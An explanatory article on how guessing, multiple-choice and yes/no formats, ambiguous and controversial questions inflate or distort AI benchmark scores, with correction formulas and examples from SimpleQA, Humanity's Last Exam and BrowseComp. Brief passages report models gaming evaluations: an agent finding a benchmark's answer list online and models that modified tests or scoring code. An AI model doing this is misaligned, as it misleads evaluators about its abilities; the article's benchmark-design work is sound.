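# Answer hacking in AI benchmarks: removing guessable and ambiguous questions

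## How guessing gets into a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Developers test a model on the questions and publish the share it gets right, which readers take as a measure of what the model knows or can work out. The score is misleading when the model reaches right answers some other way. How often this happens depends a good deal on the form of the questions, so some benchmark designers now exclude questions that are ambiguous, controversial, multiple-choice or answerable with yes or no.

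Tungsten is the chemical element with atomic number 74. A designer can ask about this fact in a yes/no question ("Is tungsten the element with atomic number 74?"), a question with four options ("Which element has atomic number 74: tantalum, tungsten, rhenium or osmium?") or an open question, which shows no options ("Which element has atomic number 74?"). Each version is an item, which consists of a question, its expected answer (the key) and a grading rule. The key is "yes" in the yes/no item and "tungsten" in the other two. The open item's grading rule should also accept "wolfram", another name for the same metal. Tantalum, rhenium and osmium are distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice item.

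A model that knows no chemistry can still get any of these items right by guessing. The chance level, or success rate of a blind guess, is one half for yes/no items and one quarter for items with four options. The open item lists no options, so a correct guess is much less likely. Its odds depend on the answer space, the set of answers a test-taker could plausibly give. There are 118 known elements, so a blind guess succeeds less than 1% of the time. A model that vaguely associates 74 with a heavy metal has fewer candidates and better odds.

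### What counts as answer hacking

Answer hacking is reaching the expected answer by guessing or by a cue, such as an option that looks unlike the others, without the knowledge or reasoning the question is meant to test. The term is not standard, and *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on training agents that search the web, applies the similar phrase "benchmark-answer hacking" to agents that find the benchmark's own answers. While working on a question from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search problems, one agent found a GitHub page reporting a mistake in the answer list and read the corrected spelling there, but the judge still marked its final answer wrong.

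Benchmark designers describe resistance to guessing in several ways. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which presents a benchmark of research-level physics, warns that multiple choice allows "shortcut guessing and easy hacking" and asks for "guess-resistant" answers, such as arrays of decimal numbers or complicated symbolic expressions. The contributors' guidelines in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) call for an "unguessable" answer, meaning that a reader who may guess several times but works out none of the details should have no realistic chance of hitting it. This rules out even an open question whose answer is probably 0, 1 or 2. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) refers to answers specific enough to be unlikely guesses. Its designers considered this when they reviewed questions that only one model had solved, and they dropped 23 of them.

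*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses the term "shortcut hacking" for correct answers to science problems that a model reaches by an illegitimate route. *FEVO* (2025), a paper on training a language model for finance, counts lucky guesses as "reward hacking", the usual machine learning term for getting a reward without doing the intended task.

Contamination is a separate fault, in which a model repeats answers it saw in its training data (Reiter, 2025, *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*). Tampering with the grader is another. NIST, the US standards agency, cites models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

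These distinctions matter because the faults need different remedies. Fresh, unpublished questions deal with contamination, but a new yes/no question is as easy to guess as an old one. A right answer alone also doesn't show which fault produced it. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of how agents and people search collections of documents, used question format to separate luck from memorization. Its classifier sorted correctly guessed answers into those for yes/no questions, those for questions naming two choices, and the rest. Luck is a fair explanation for a right answer when there are only two possible replies, but memorization is more likely when the question asks for a particular name or date.

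### The guessing formula

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and picks blindly among m options on the rest. It gets every item it knows, plus one in m of the others:

score = k + (1 − k)/m

Suppose the same model, with k fixed at 40%, answers three types of question. On open items with a very large answer space, it scores 40%. On items with four options, it also guesses a quarter of the remaining 60% correctly, which adds 15 points and raises its score to 55%. On yes/no items, it guesses half of the remainder correctly and scores 70%.

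Solving for k turns an observed score back into an estimate of knowledge:

k = (m × score − 1)/(m − 1)

For the four-option test, this gives (4 × 0.55 − 1)/3, which is again 0.40. A score at chance becomes zero, and a score below chance becomes negative.

Educators have long had a slightly different form of this correction. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of choices per item. On a four-choice test, a blind guesser gets about three items wrong for each one right, so the marker takes off a point for every three wrong answers. Someone who guesses on all 40 items of such a test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, which gives a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. When the test-taker leaves nothing blank, dividing Frary's formula by the number of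 items gives the expression for k above.

Guessing helps weak models most, so it shrinks the gaps between models. With four options per item, a model that knows nothing gains 25 points, while a model that knows 90% of the answers gains 2.5. If one model knows 40% of the material and another knows 50%, they score 10 points apart on open items, 7.5 points apart with four options and 5 points apart on yes/no items. Their order stays the same on average. Correcting the scores for guessing does not change the order either, because, as Frary points out, the corrected scores are a linear transformation of the raw ones when nobody skips an item. The correction therefore cannot fix a ranking that lucky guesses have changed, but it is useful for reading a score as a level of knowledge or for comparing scores across formats.

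### What guessing costs in precision

A model that guesses blindly among m options gets 1/m of the questions right on average, but its actual share varies by luck. The correction for guessing subtracts only the average, so luck still affects rankings.

The size of the effect follows from the variance of the corrected score. Suppose a designer draws n items at random from a large pool, and let p stand for the expected score, k + (1 − k)/m. Treating the items as independent, the share the model gets right has variance p(1 − p)/n. To estimate k, the designer multiplies that share by m/(m − 1) and subtracts a constant. Subtracting a constant leaves the variance alone, while multiplying by a factor multiplies the variance by the factor squared. So:

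variance of the estimate of k = (m/(m − 1))² × p(1 − p)/n

For k = 40% and four options, the variance of the corrected score is (4/3)² × 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.44, divided by n. For yes/no items it is 2² × 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.84, divided by n. Open items need no correction, and their variance is 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24, divided by n. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of items, so matching the precision of a test with open items takes about 1.8 times as many four-option items (0.44/0.24) or 3.5 times as many yes/no items (0.84/0.24).

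| Format | Expected score at k = 40% | Standard error of k with 200 items | Items that match the precision of 200 open items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Four options | 55% | 4.7 points | 367 |
| Yes/no | 70% | 6.5 points | 700 |

Writing p out in terms of k and simplifying gives a general rule. The number of items has to grow by a factor of

1 + 1/(k(m − 1))

Because k is in the denominator, the penalty is worst on hard tests. At k = 5%, a designer needs about 7.7 times as many four-option items as open ones, and 21 times as many yes/no items. Even with ten options, the factor is 3.2. Designers now want to build hard tests. The Leipzig contributors, for example, could submit only questions that at most three of the project's five models had answered correctly.

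Yes/no items are quick to mark and often quick to write, so 700 of them may well take less time than 200 good open questions. With enough items, a designer could average out much of the effect of guessing and correct for the rest, but only if the guesses are blind.

### When the guesses are better than blind

Test theorists long ago abandoned the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". Most test-takers know something about most questions and use it to rule out options.

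Frary gives the example of a test-taker who knows none of the answers to 24 five-choice items but can eliminate two wrong choices on each. Guessing among the remaining three, this person can expect 8 right and 16 wrong. The formula gives 8 − 16/4, so the person gains 4 points on average from partial elimination and guessing.

The same thing happens to the model that knows 40% of the answers. If it can rule out one distractor on each four-option item it doesn't know, it scores 60%, which the correction lowers to 47%. If it can rule out two, it scores 70%, and the corrected score is 60%, one and a half times the true figure. Adding more items would make these estimates more precise without removing the error.

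Ruling out options also takes knowledge, and for some purposes a test should reward it, since choosing well among candidates is a useful skill. But the corrected score then no longer estimates how many answers the model could have produced. Frary is firm that corrected scores do not match scores on a comparable fill-in-the-blank test, partly because people recognize answers they could not have supplied. Models show the same gap. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give an example in which DeepSeek v3 picks the right option on a multiple-choice item but answers wrongly when it sees the question without the options. They also found that the options alone can reveal the correct answer.

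Guessing from the answer options is a larger worry for current models than for older ones. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, with the options either shown before the model starts reasoning or left out. Models trained to reason at length were especially good at exploiting the options, and sometimes scored much higher with them than on open versions of the same questions. Long reasoning gives a model more room to work backward from an option to see whether it fits, or to eliminate unlikely ones.

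The correction for guessing can also underestimate what a model knows. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) shows that a test-taker with false beliefs will always have a lower expected score than one who knows nothing, because false beliefs lead them to choose wrong options. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers, confidently holds a wrong answer for another 20%, and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. It scores 50%, which the correction reduces to 33%, below the 40% it knows. A designer who sees only the score cannot tell how large each error is.

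Test theorists deal with part of this by estimating the success rate of guesses from data. Their usual tool is the three-parameter logistic model, which, according to van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, Birnbaum introduced in 1968. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, starts from a test-taker with some level of ability, written θ. The chance of knowing the answer to an item rises with θ along an S-shaped curve. A test-taker who does not know the answer guesses, and guesses correctly with probability c. In the form that Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, sets out, the chance of a right answer is

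P(θ) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp[−1.7a(θ − b)])

Here b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The guessing parameter, c, is the value the curve approaches for test-takers of very low ability. Replacing c with 1/m and the S-shaped part with k gives the guessing formula again. Birnbaum notes that blind choice among five options would make c equal to 1/5. But he calls the assumption that test-takers either know the answer or guess "highly schematized" and says the curve is useful without it. An analyst can fit c to the responses and may find it above or below 1/m.

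Harris puts typical values of c below 0.3, and close to zero when test-takers have to supply the answer themselves. In one of Harris's worked examples, a test-taker of a certain ability has a 47% chance of correctly answering an item with c = 0.12. If c were zero, the chance would be 40%.

The model has limits for benchmark designers. It assigns each item a single value of c for all test-takers, but an AI model's skill at eliminating options depends on what it knows. Any advantage from elimination that grows with ability ends up in the rising part of the curve, where it looks like knowledge. The estimates also need a lot of data. Harris gives a minimum of roughly 1,000 test-takers for LOGIST, a common program at the time, which is far more than a designer with results from thirty models has.

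### Why multiple choice spread, and what designers now leave out

Multiple choice became popular because it made marking cheap and consistent. Frederick Kelly, who finished a doctoral thesis in Kansas in 1914, was bothered that different teachers judged the same kind of work differently, according to a passage from Anya Kamenetz's book *The Test* in Hack Education's *multiple choice testing machines* (2015). To fix this, he devised a timed reading test with predetermined answers, which a whole group of pupils could take at once without writing a sentence. It was published as *The Kansas silent reading test* (1915).

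The US Army first used multiple choice on a large scale in 1917, in Robert Yerkes's intelligence tests for soldiers. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recounts that marking by hand remained a bottleneck until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on machines to do it. The format reached language models through human exams, which researchers had already used to test earlier systems. It suited language models for Kelly's reasons. A correct free answer can take many forms, and a program that recognizes them all is hard to write, while checking whether a model chose option B is trivial. By Balepur and colleagues' count, multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard.

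Guessable questions also cause problems in training data. In the kind of reinforcement learning that *FEVO* describes, a correct final answer earns a reward for all the reasoning before it, so a lucky guess reinforces any bad reasoning that preceded it. *FEVO* therefore rewrote its multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. *Big-Math* (2025), a collection of math problems for the same kind of training, uses filters to catch multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions.

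Designers who want guess-resistant items commonly rule out four kinds of question:

- **Ambiguous questions**, because a model can get full marks for a speculative answer where a careful one would decline, as *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) found with "Who developed the CPU?", for which "John von Neumann" earned full credit.
- **Controversial questions**, because the key records one defensible opinion among several, and a model that matches it has shown agreement with the question's author rather than knowledge.
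- **Multiple-choice questions**, because the key is already on the page, among a few rivals that a model can compare and eliminate.
- **Yes/no questions**, because a model that knows nothing gets half of them right.

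## Writing questions that have one definite answer

Benchmark designers use open questions with many possible answers to prevent guessing, but this works only if each question has one correct answer. When two answers are defensible, a solver who knows both still has to guess which one is in the answer key.

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is a capital of Georgia?" Atlanta is the capital of the US state and Tbilisi is the capital of the country. If the answer key lists only "Atlanta", a model that has never come across the country gets the point every time, while a model that knows both capitals and has no reason to prefer either gets it half the time.

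In the logistic model described above, an ambiguous item has a steepness close to zero. Sung and colleagues explain that the chance of a right answer then stays near one half however skilled the solver is, so the item cannot separate strong solvers from weak ones. The Georgia question is worse when "Atlanta" is the only accepted answer, because the better-informed model is less likely to be marked right.

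The effect on a whole benchmark is easy to work out. Suppose a share u of the items have r equally good readings each, and the key records only one of them. A model that knows the answers under every reading still has to pick one, so a model that knows a share k of the material scores

score = k × (1 − u + u/r)

If one item in ten has two readings, the term in brackets is 0.95, so a model that knows 90% of the material loses 4.5 percentage points and one that knows 10% loses half a point. Ambiguity lowers the scores of strong models most, which narrows the gap between strong and weak models, as blind guessing does. To correct for ambiguity, a designer would have to find out how many items are ambiguous, and at that point it makes more sense to fix them.

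### Six faults and their repairs

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions with unusually specific rules for writing them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rules and lists faults that remained despite them. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) gathers examples from other question sets. The Hebrew example below is a sample question from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from subject experts.

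| Fault | Example | Repair | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing assumption | The distance between two cities, with no word on driving or flying | Add the condition | Wei and colleagues |
| Term with two readings | "The Giants", a football team and a baseball team | Name the sport and the city | Huang and colleagues |
| Several correct answers | The year an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, which it did in 2014 and 2015 | Accept both years, or ask for the first | Wei and colleagues |
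| Answer that changes | Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* | Add "in Season 13" | Wei and colleagues |
| Unclear precision or format | Where the Obamas met: "Chicago", or the name of a law firm | Ask "which city" or "which company" | Wei and colleagues |
| Expert disagreement | The closed syllables in a Hebrew psalm, which depend on how scholars reconstruct the pronunciation | Name the tradition and the scholars to follow, or drop the item | Phan and colleagues |

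One question can have several faults. The question that gave Huang and colleagues their title comes from Natural Questions, an older benchmark of real search queries. It leaves open which championship, what counts as rich, and when. The answer key lists Manchester City, so OpenAI's GPT-4o was marked wrong for answering Leicester City. Leicester City arguably fits the question better, because the Championship is the second tier of English football, where Leicester played in 2023–24, while Manchester City has been in the tier above since 2002.

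Benchmark designers differ on how to specify the date in a question. Wei and colleagues banned questions that added "as of 2023", which they found contrived, and had writers refer to something like a season of a show instead. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had instructions to make law questions time-bound, adding "as of 2024" if necessary. The different rules suit their subjects, since television seasons are numbered, but a legislature can change a statute at any time, which makes a calendar date the clearest way to specify the time.

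Numbers need a stated tolerance as well as a unit. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up SimpleQA and found that its automatic grader wavered over near misses. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour by 1913. The key is 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Haas and colleagues replaced a general instruction about significant figures with an accepted range for each key. For a count of 8,282 UN volunteers, the grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, about 1% either way. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score averages accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the ones the model attempted.)

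Accepting a range of answers doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. Haas and colleagues print an example that gives the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, as 33.7738, with a narrow range around it. That number is the city's longitude, and its latitude is about 14 degrees south.

A designer can check a question for a second correct answer with a screening prompt like the one in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026). The designer gives a language model the question, the key and a pool of candidate answers, and asks whether any other candidate is also fully correct. Related or partly true answers do not count. The check covers only the answers in the pool, so it makes sense to add the wrong answers that strong models give most often.

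A multiple-choice question needs only a best answer, because the solver can compare the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), which applies a checklist from educational testing, requires "exactly one best answer with no equally correct alternatives". An open question gives the solver no options to compare, so it must have only one correct answer, or the designer must list all the correct ones.

### How common the problem is

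Huang and colleagues tried to count underspecified questions, which leave out something needed to settle on one answer, in four established benchmarks. They used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to classify 3,824 questions. It flagged 16% of the sample from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53% of FRAMES, whose questions require several facts.

These counts are rough because the classifier was right on 77% of 150 questions labeled by an expert. If it wrongly flagged one in six clear questions, it would produce the TriviaQA figure even if every question in the sample were clear.

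GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on the flagged questions. One flagged question is who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". These are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The answer key lists only Mendelssohn, so Gemini received no credit for answering Wagner.

Flagged questions might simply be harder, so Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini each answer versions rewritten by the other model. GPT-4o's score, which measures word overlap with the answer key, rose from 37% to 57% on Natural Questions and from 24% to 42% on FRAMES. Gemini's score rose by 11 and 9 points on the same sets but fell by 1.6 points on TriviaQA. The rewriting model had seen the key, and Huang and colleagues call the results an upper bound. The new questions shared few words with the keys, so copying is an unlikely explanation,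 but a question can narrow the choice of answers without using any word from the key.

The cleaning of SimpleQA gives a smaller and probably more reliable estimate. Haas and colleagues removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or had conflicting sources, corrected others, and dropped numerical questions whose sources differed from the answer key by more than 5%. Together with the accepted ranges, these changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points. OpenAI had already screened the set for ambiguity, so a designer starting from unscreened questions should expect a larger effect.

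Newer systems still have trouble working out missing details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tests research agents, which search the web and write up what they find, on requests with details omitted or obscured. Changing a single key detail in this way made the answers less complete for a large proportion of requests. Completeness fell most when limits on scope were removed or technical terms were obscured, while removing a user's preferences often made no significant difference. These were requests for reports rather than benchmark items, but scope and terminology look like the first things for a question writer to check.

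### The rules of three well-known benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and BrowseComp all require questions to have a single answer, but they enforce this differently. Early scores on SimpleQA and BrowseComp are out of date (GPT-4o's 38% on SimpleQA is from 2024), but newer benchmarks still build on the rules of both. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) and InfoQ (2025) give secondary accounts of how the BrowseComp writers worked.

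| | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Objectively correct and "univocal" | Single, indisputable and stable over time | Short, with properties that together fit one person, place or thing |
| Difficulty | All the test models fail, or all but one on multiple-choice items | At least one of four model answers is wrong | Leading models fail, five Google searches do not show the answer on their first page, and another person cannot solve it in ten minutes |
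| Check on the key | Experts review the question and its solution | A second person answers without seeing the key | Anyone can compare the answer with the listed properties |

SimpleQA has the most direct test for ambiguity. ChatGPT-based classifiers first flagged questions with missing units, answers that change over time or more than one answer, and these went back to their writers. A second person then answered each question without seeing the key, and judged whether it had a single, indisputable answer that would stay the same. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers matched and the pair had found sources on two different websites. If two careful people read a question differently, their answers will usually differ. The method misses an ambiguous question when both people happen to choose the same reading, which may be one reason about 3% of the finished questions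 still had errors.

Phan and colleagues asked reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields to judge questions rather than answer them. The reviewers scored submissions from 0 to 5 and suggested changes, and then organizers and selected reviewers approved the best. Writers had to explain non-standard jargon and round numerical answers to two or three decimals at most. Questions that required a proof or an explanation scored 0 because an automatic grader cannot mark the answers properly.

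The review's weak point was the short time spent on each question, an estimated three to five minutes. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. A reviewer can spot a vague term in a quick reading but often has to work the problem to notice a missing assumption. In a later audit, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public questions.

The difficulty test may have raised the share of faulty questions. Contributors could submit only questions that the models had failed, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts reached review. But models also fail questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions are faulty, and the models fail 90% of the faulty ones but only 20% of the sound ones. Then 45 faulty questions and 190 sound ones pass the test, and the faulty share rises from 5% to 19%.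 SimpleQA and BrowseComp also selected for model failure, so they carry the same risk. A designer who filters for difficulty needs to check the answer key more strictly afterwards than one who does not.

According to Allabadi and colleagues, each BrowseComp writer started with the answer, which was a person, place or thing, and then chose a set of properties that would together identify it. The answer to one question is a short-lived TV series of the 1990s, and the clues describe three members of its cast: one came from Tennessee, another had immigrated from the Caribbean, and the third had a father who worked in law enforcement for over thirty years. According to InfoQ, the aim was to make facts "hard to find but easy to verify".

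Anyone with the name of the series can check these properties in a few minutes. Showing that no other series has them would mean going through the casts of every short-lived series of the decade, and the question doesn't define "short-lived". When a question is written backward from its answer, it is easy to confirm that the answer is right but hard to rule out others. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark on the same pattern, requires its writers to avoid questions with several plausible answers and questions whose answers change over time. Strong models can help enforce such a rule, because the designer can check whether any answer they give that differs from the key also has the required properties.

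### When a clarification gives something away

Majurski and Matuszek (*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, 2026) more than doubled a model's score on part of Humanity's Last Exam by rewriting the questions to make them less ambiguous. They used chemistry and biology questions that the research organization FutureHouse had checked and matched with published literature. For each question, a language model removed the answer from the supporting text, leaving only background. A rewriting model then used this background to state hidden assumptions and clarify the question.

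Majurski and Matuszek used three models to rewrite questions (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B) and tested 19 models on the rewritten questions, ranging from a Gemma model with one billion parameters to GPT-5. The tested models saw the new question without the background. With gpt-oss-20b as the rewriter, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 13.9% to 37.2%. The average gain across all models and question sets was 13 points. Most of the question sets were older collections of factual questions.

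However, the rewritten questions may have given away part of the answer, since the rewriting model was given the answer key, though with instructions not to reveal it. Majurski and Matuszek therefore had another language model rate how much each version of a question gave away the answer, and they discarded any rewrite rated higher than the original. They also discarded rewrites that differed too much in meaning from the original.

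One of their examples shows how hard it is to clarify a question without hinting at the answer. The original question is what kind of lasers zinc sulfide crystals are used in. The new version is which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers generally operate in. This is a fair clarification, because "kind" could mean many things, but it also narrows the possible answers to a few bands, such as infrared and ultraviolet. The background text mentions the lasers without describing them, so the rewriting model must have taken the reference to the spectrum from the answer key or from its training. A check for shared words, like the one Huang and colleagues used, would not catch this type of hint.

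Two of the study's comparisons also leave open the possibility that information from the answer key leaked into the rewritten questions. On most of the older factual sets, models did worse on the original question with the background attached than on the rewritten question alone. Majurski and Matuszek describe the two conditions as equal in information, but only the model that rewrote the questions had seen the key. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rewritten questions brought no consistent gain over the original questions plus background, so the background facts may have helped there as much as the clearer wording did.

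In the second comparison, each model had to do its own rewriting before answering, and the improvement disappeared. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering work better as separate steps. But a model rewriting its own test question doesn't have the answer key, so the improvement would also have disappeared if it came from the key leaking into the rewritten questions.

The jump to 37.2% therefore does not measure how ambiguous Humanity's Last Exam was, though some of the gain probably does come from clearer questions. To find out how much, an experimenter could give the rewriting model the background without the answer key, or ask experts who have not seen the key to list what each question leaves out. Withholding the key is also useful in ordinary editing. After adding a clarification, an editor should count the plausible answers again, because the change can make the question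 easier to guess.

### Whether to exclude controversial questions

Better wording cannot always settle a disagreement about the answer to a question. When competent people are split between two answers, a model that picks one of them at random will match the answer key half the time. A developer could also raise the score by training the model to share the question writer's opinions, which would not make it more capable.

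Phan and colleagues therefore excluded subjective questions and had reviewers give a score of 0 to any question about what is ethical. They accepted questions in philosophy and psychology, but reviewers usually looked for a book, paper or standard theory that supported the answer. Naming a source can give a question a definite answer. For example, a writer could replace "Is it wrong to eat meat?", which has no answer that everyone must accept, with a question about the argument Peter Singer makes in *Animal Liberation*. The new question tests whether a model knows the debate, but not how well it can weigh the arguments.

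That loss is the main argument against excluding contested questions. Doctors, judges and policy analysts spend much of their time on questions that divide their colleagues. A benchmark without such questions covers only the settled part of a field, and a model could do well on it while being badly overconfident about the rest. Excluding them completely may not be possible. Despite the rules, experts disagreed with about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

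Some disagreements between reviewers go away once they share what they know. Phan and colleagues report that the figure for the same sample would have been 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. In several cases, a reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. It is worth letting the reviewers and the author see each other's reasons before dropping a question as controversial.

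Designers can also keep doubtful items and mark them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could not settle the validity of 689 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, in some cases because experts still disagreed. They released these questions separately, labelling each with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Sung and colleagues instead give such items less weight. Their measure of how much harder a question is for models than for people shrinks when the estimated chance of a correct answer varies among skilled people. Both approaches limit the damage from disputed answer keys, but neither tests how a model handles a dispute.

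Another option is to allow several correct answers. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 1,604 questions with at least two correct options each, and a model must select all of them for full marks. But Xu, Cui and colleagues also filtered out subjective wording and dropped any question on which their three annotators could not agree. Allowing several answers suits questions where all of those answers are accepted. If the answer key for a disputed question listed every defensible answer, a model could get full marks by picking any of them without noticing the dispute.

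A graded answer key would give each answer credit in proportion to the share of experts who prefer it. If seven in ten doctors prefer one treatment and three prefer another, the first earns 0.7 points and the second 0.3. A model then does best by always choosing the majority's preference, so its score doesn't measure whether it can recognize that doctors disagree. Asking the model what percentage of doctors prefer the first treatment, and scoring its answer by the distance from 70%, is more informative.

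This takes many more experts than most benchmark designers can hire. With ten doctors, the standard error of that 70% is about 14 points, and it takes roughly 100 to bring it below 5. Guessing is also still a problem, since a model that answers 50% to every question misses by only 20 points here. A designer would have to report the score for that constant answer, much as a multiple-choice test needs its chance level reported. Because these questions are scored so differently, they belong in a separate set with its own results.

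## Yes/no questions and open questions with few plausible answers

A yes/no question can have an undisputed answer and still make a poor benchmark item, because random guessing is right 50% of the time. A model may also prefer one of the two answers, which can make it appear to know more or less than it does, depending on how many of the questions have that answer.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on several tasks, including saying whether a number is prime. The prime number test first used 500 numbers, all prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 labeled 97.6% of these correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

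AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* attributes most of the drop to the choice of test numbers. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. Because the test contained only primes, a change in the model's default guess looked like a large loss of ability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and on this balanced test GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 84.0% to 51.1% in the June version. That version labeled about 99% of the numbers composite. It was right about nearly all the composites but only 2.4% of the primes, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only composites.

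AI as Normal Technology concluded that the models were all equally bad at the task. The balanced test supports this for the June version of GPT-4, but the March version probably had some skill. Chen and colleagues checked eight randomly chosen answers in which the March version showed its reasoning. The logic was mostly sound, and seven of the conclusions were correct. The June version left out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and its replies averaged four characters.

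### What a constant answer scores

Suppose a share q of the items have the key "yes", and a model that knows nothing answers "yes" a share g of the time. Its expected score is

score = qg + (1 − q)(1 − g)

Such a model does best by giving the more common answer every time, which scores q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If the correct answer is "yes" for 300 of 1,000 questions, always answering "no" scores 70%. A designer should publish that figure beside the models' results, because readers will otherwise compare them with 50%. A model that knows 40% of the answers and says "no" to everything else would score 82% on this set (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70), if the questions it doesn't know have the same proportion of "yes" and "no" answers. The usual correction for guessing reduces 82% to 64%, which is still far above the 40% that the model knows.

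With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" keys, the score is 50% whatever g is. Balancing the keys is easy, since a writer can often turn a "yes" item into a "no" item by changing a name or a number. But balancing doesn't remove a model's preference for one answer. A model that gets 95% of the "no" items and 35% of the "yes" items right scores 65% on a balanced set, which looks like modest skill on both kinds of item.

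*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore reports the lower of the two accuracies, which would be 35% here. By this measure, always giving the same answer scores zero, though coin-flipping still scores about 50%. The study found that current models, including reasoning models, still have extreme preferences for one answer. Earlier work suggests that testers can often remove these preferences by calibration, which means measuring how a model responds to an input with no content and adjusting for it.

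### Wording that changes the answer or gives it away

The form of a question also affects how often a model says "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) took questions with two neutral options, A and B, and rephrased them as yes/no questions. In English, this increased the number of answers equivalent to B, now "no", by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. When the question asked whether the model disagreed, "no" also became more frequent for all but one model, although it then meant the opposite.

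A yes/no reply combines a verdict, the word that expresses it, and that word's position in the list of allowed answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these by flipping each one independently. In 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models and twenty moral dilemmas, response bias was widespread but took different forms in different models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the surface form of the question.

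Moral dilemmas seldom have an answer key that everyone accepts, but a designer can use the same method for factual questions. The benchmark asks both "Is 17077 prime?" and "Is 17077 composite?" and gives credit only if both answers are right. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" then scores zero, and independent coin flips score 25%. A model that guesses whether the number is prime and answers both questions consistently is still right half the time, so pairing removes the advantage of favoring one word but doesn't prevent guessing.

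A model can also guess the key from a question's wording. Statements with "always" or "never" tend to be false, because a single exception refutes them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 yes/no items contain such a word, and 270 of those have the key "no". If half of all 1,000 keys are "yes", then 470 of the other 700 items have the key "yes". A model that says "no" whenever it sees "always" or "never", and "yes" otherwise, scores 74% without knowing anything about the subject. A designer can catch this by grouping the items by suspicious words and checking that each group has about as many "yes" keys as "no" keys.

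A wrong yes/no answer also gives little information about what caused the error. In March 2023, when asked whether 17077 is prime, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then correctly reason that it is, so its graded answer was wrong although its reasoning was right. *DRNoise* (2026) plants a false document among the records a research agent searches and counts how often agents adopt the false claim. On its yes/no tasks, every valid wrong answer matches the planted one, so an agent that believed the document looks the same as one that made an unrelated mistake.

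### Open questions that are almost as easy to guess

Removing the multiple-choice options makes guessing harder only if many answers remain plausible. For example, the rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. A 4 by 4 matrix must have rank 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so a blind guess is right one time in five. A guesser can do better by ruling out 0 and 1, which leaves three plausible answers. Only a matrix of zeros has rank 0, and in a matrix of rank 1 every row is a multiple of the same row. Both are easy to recognize, so a question writer has little reason to ask about them.

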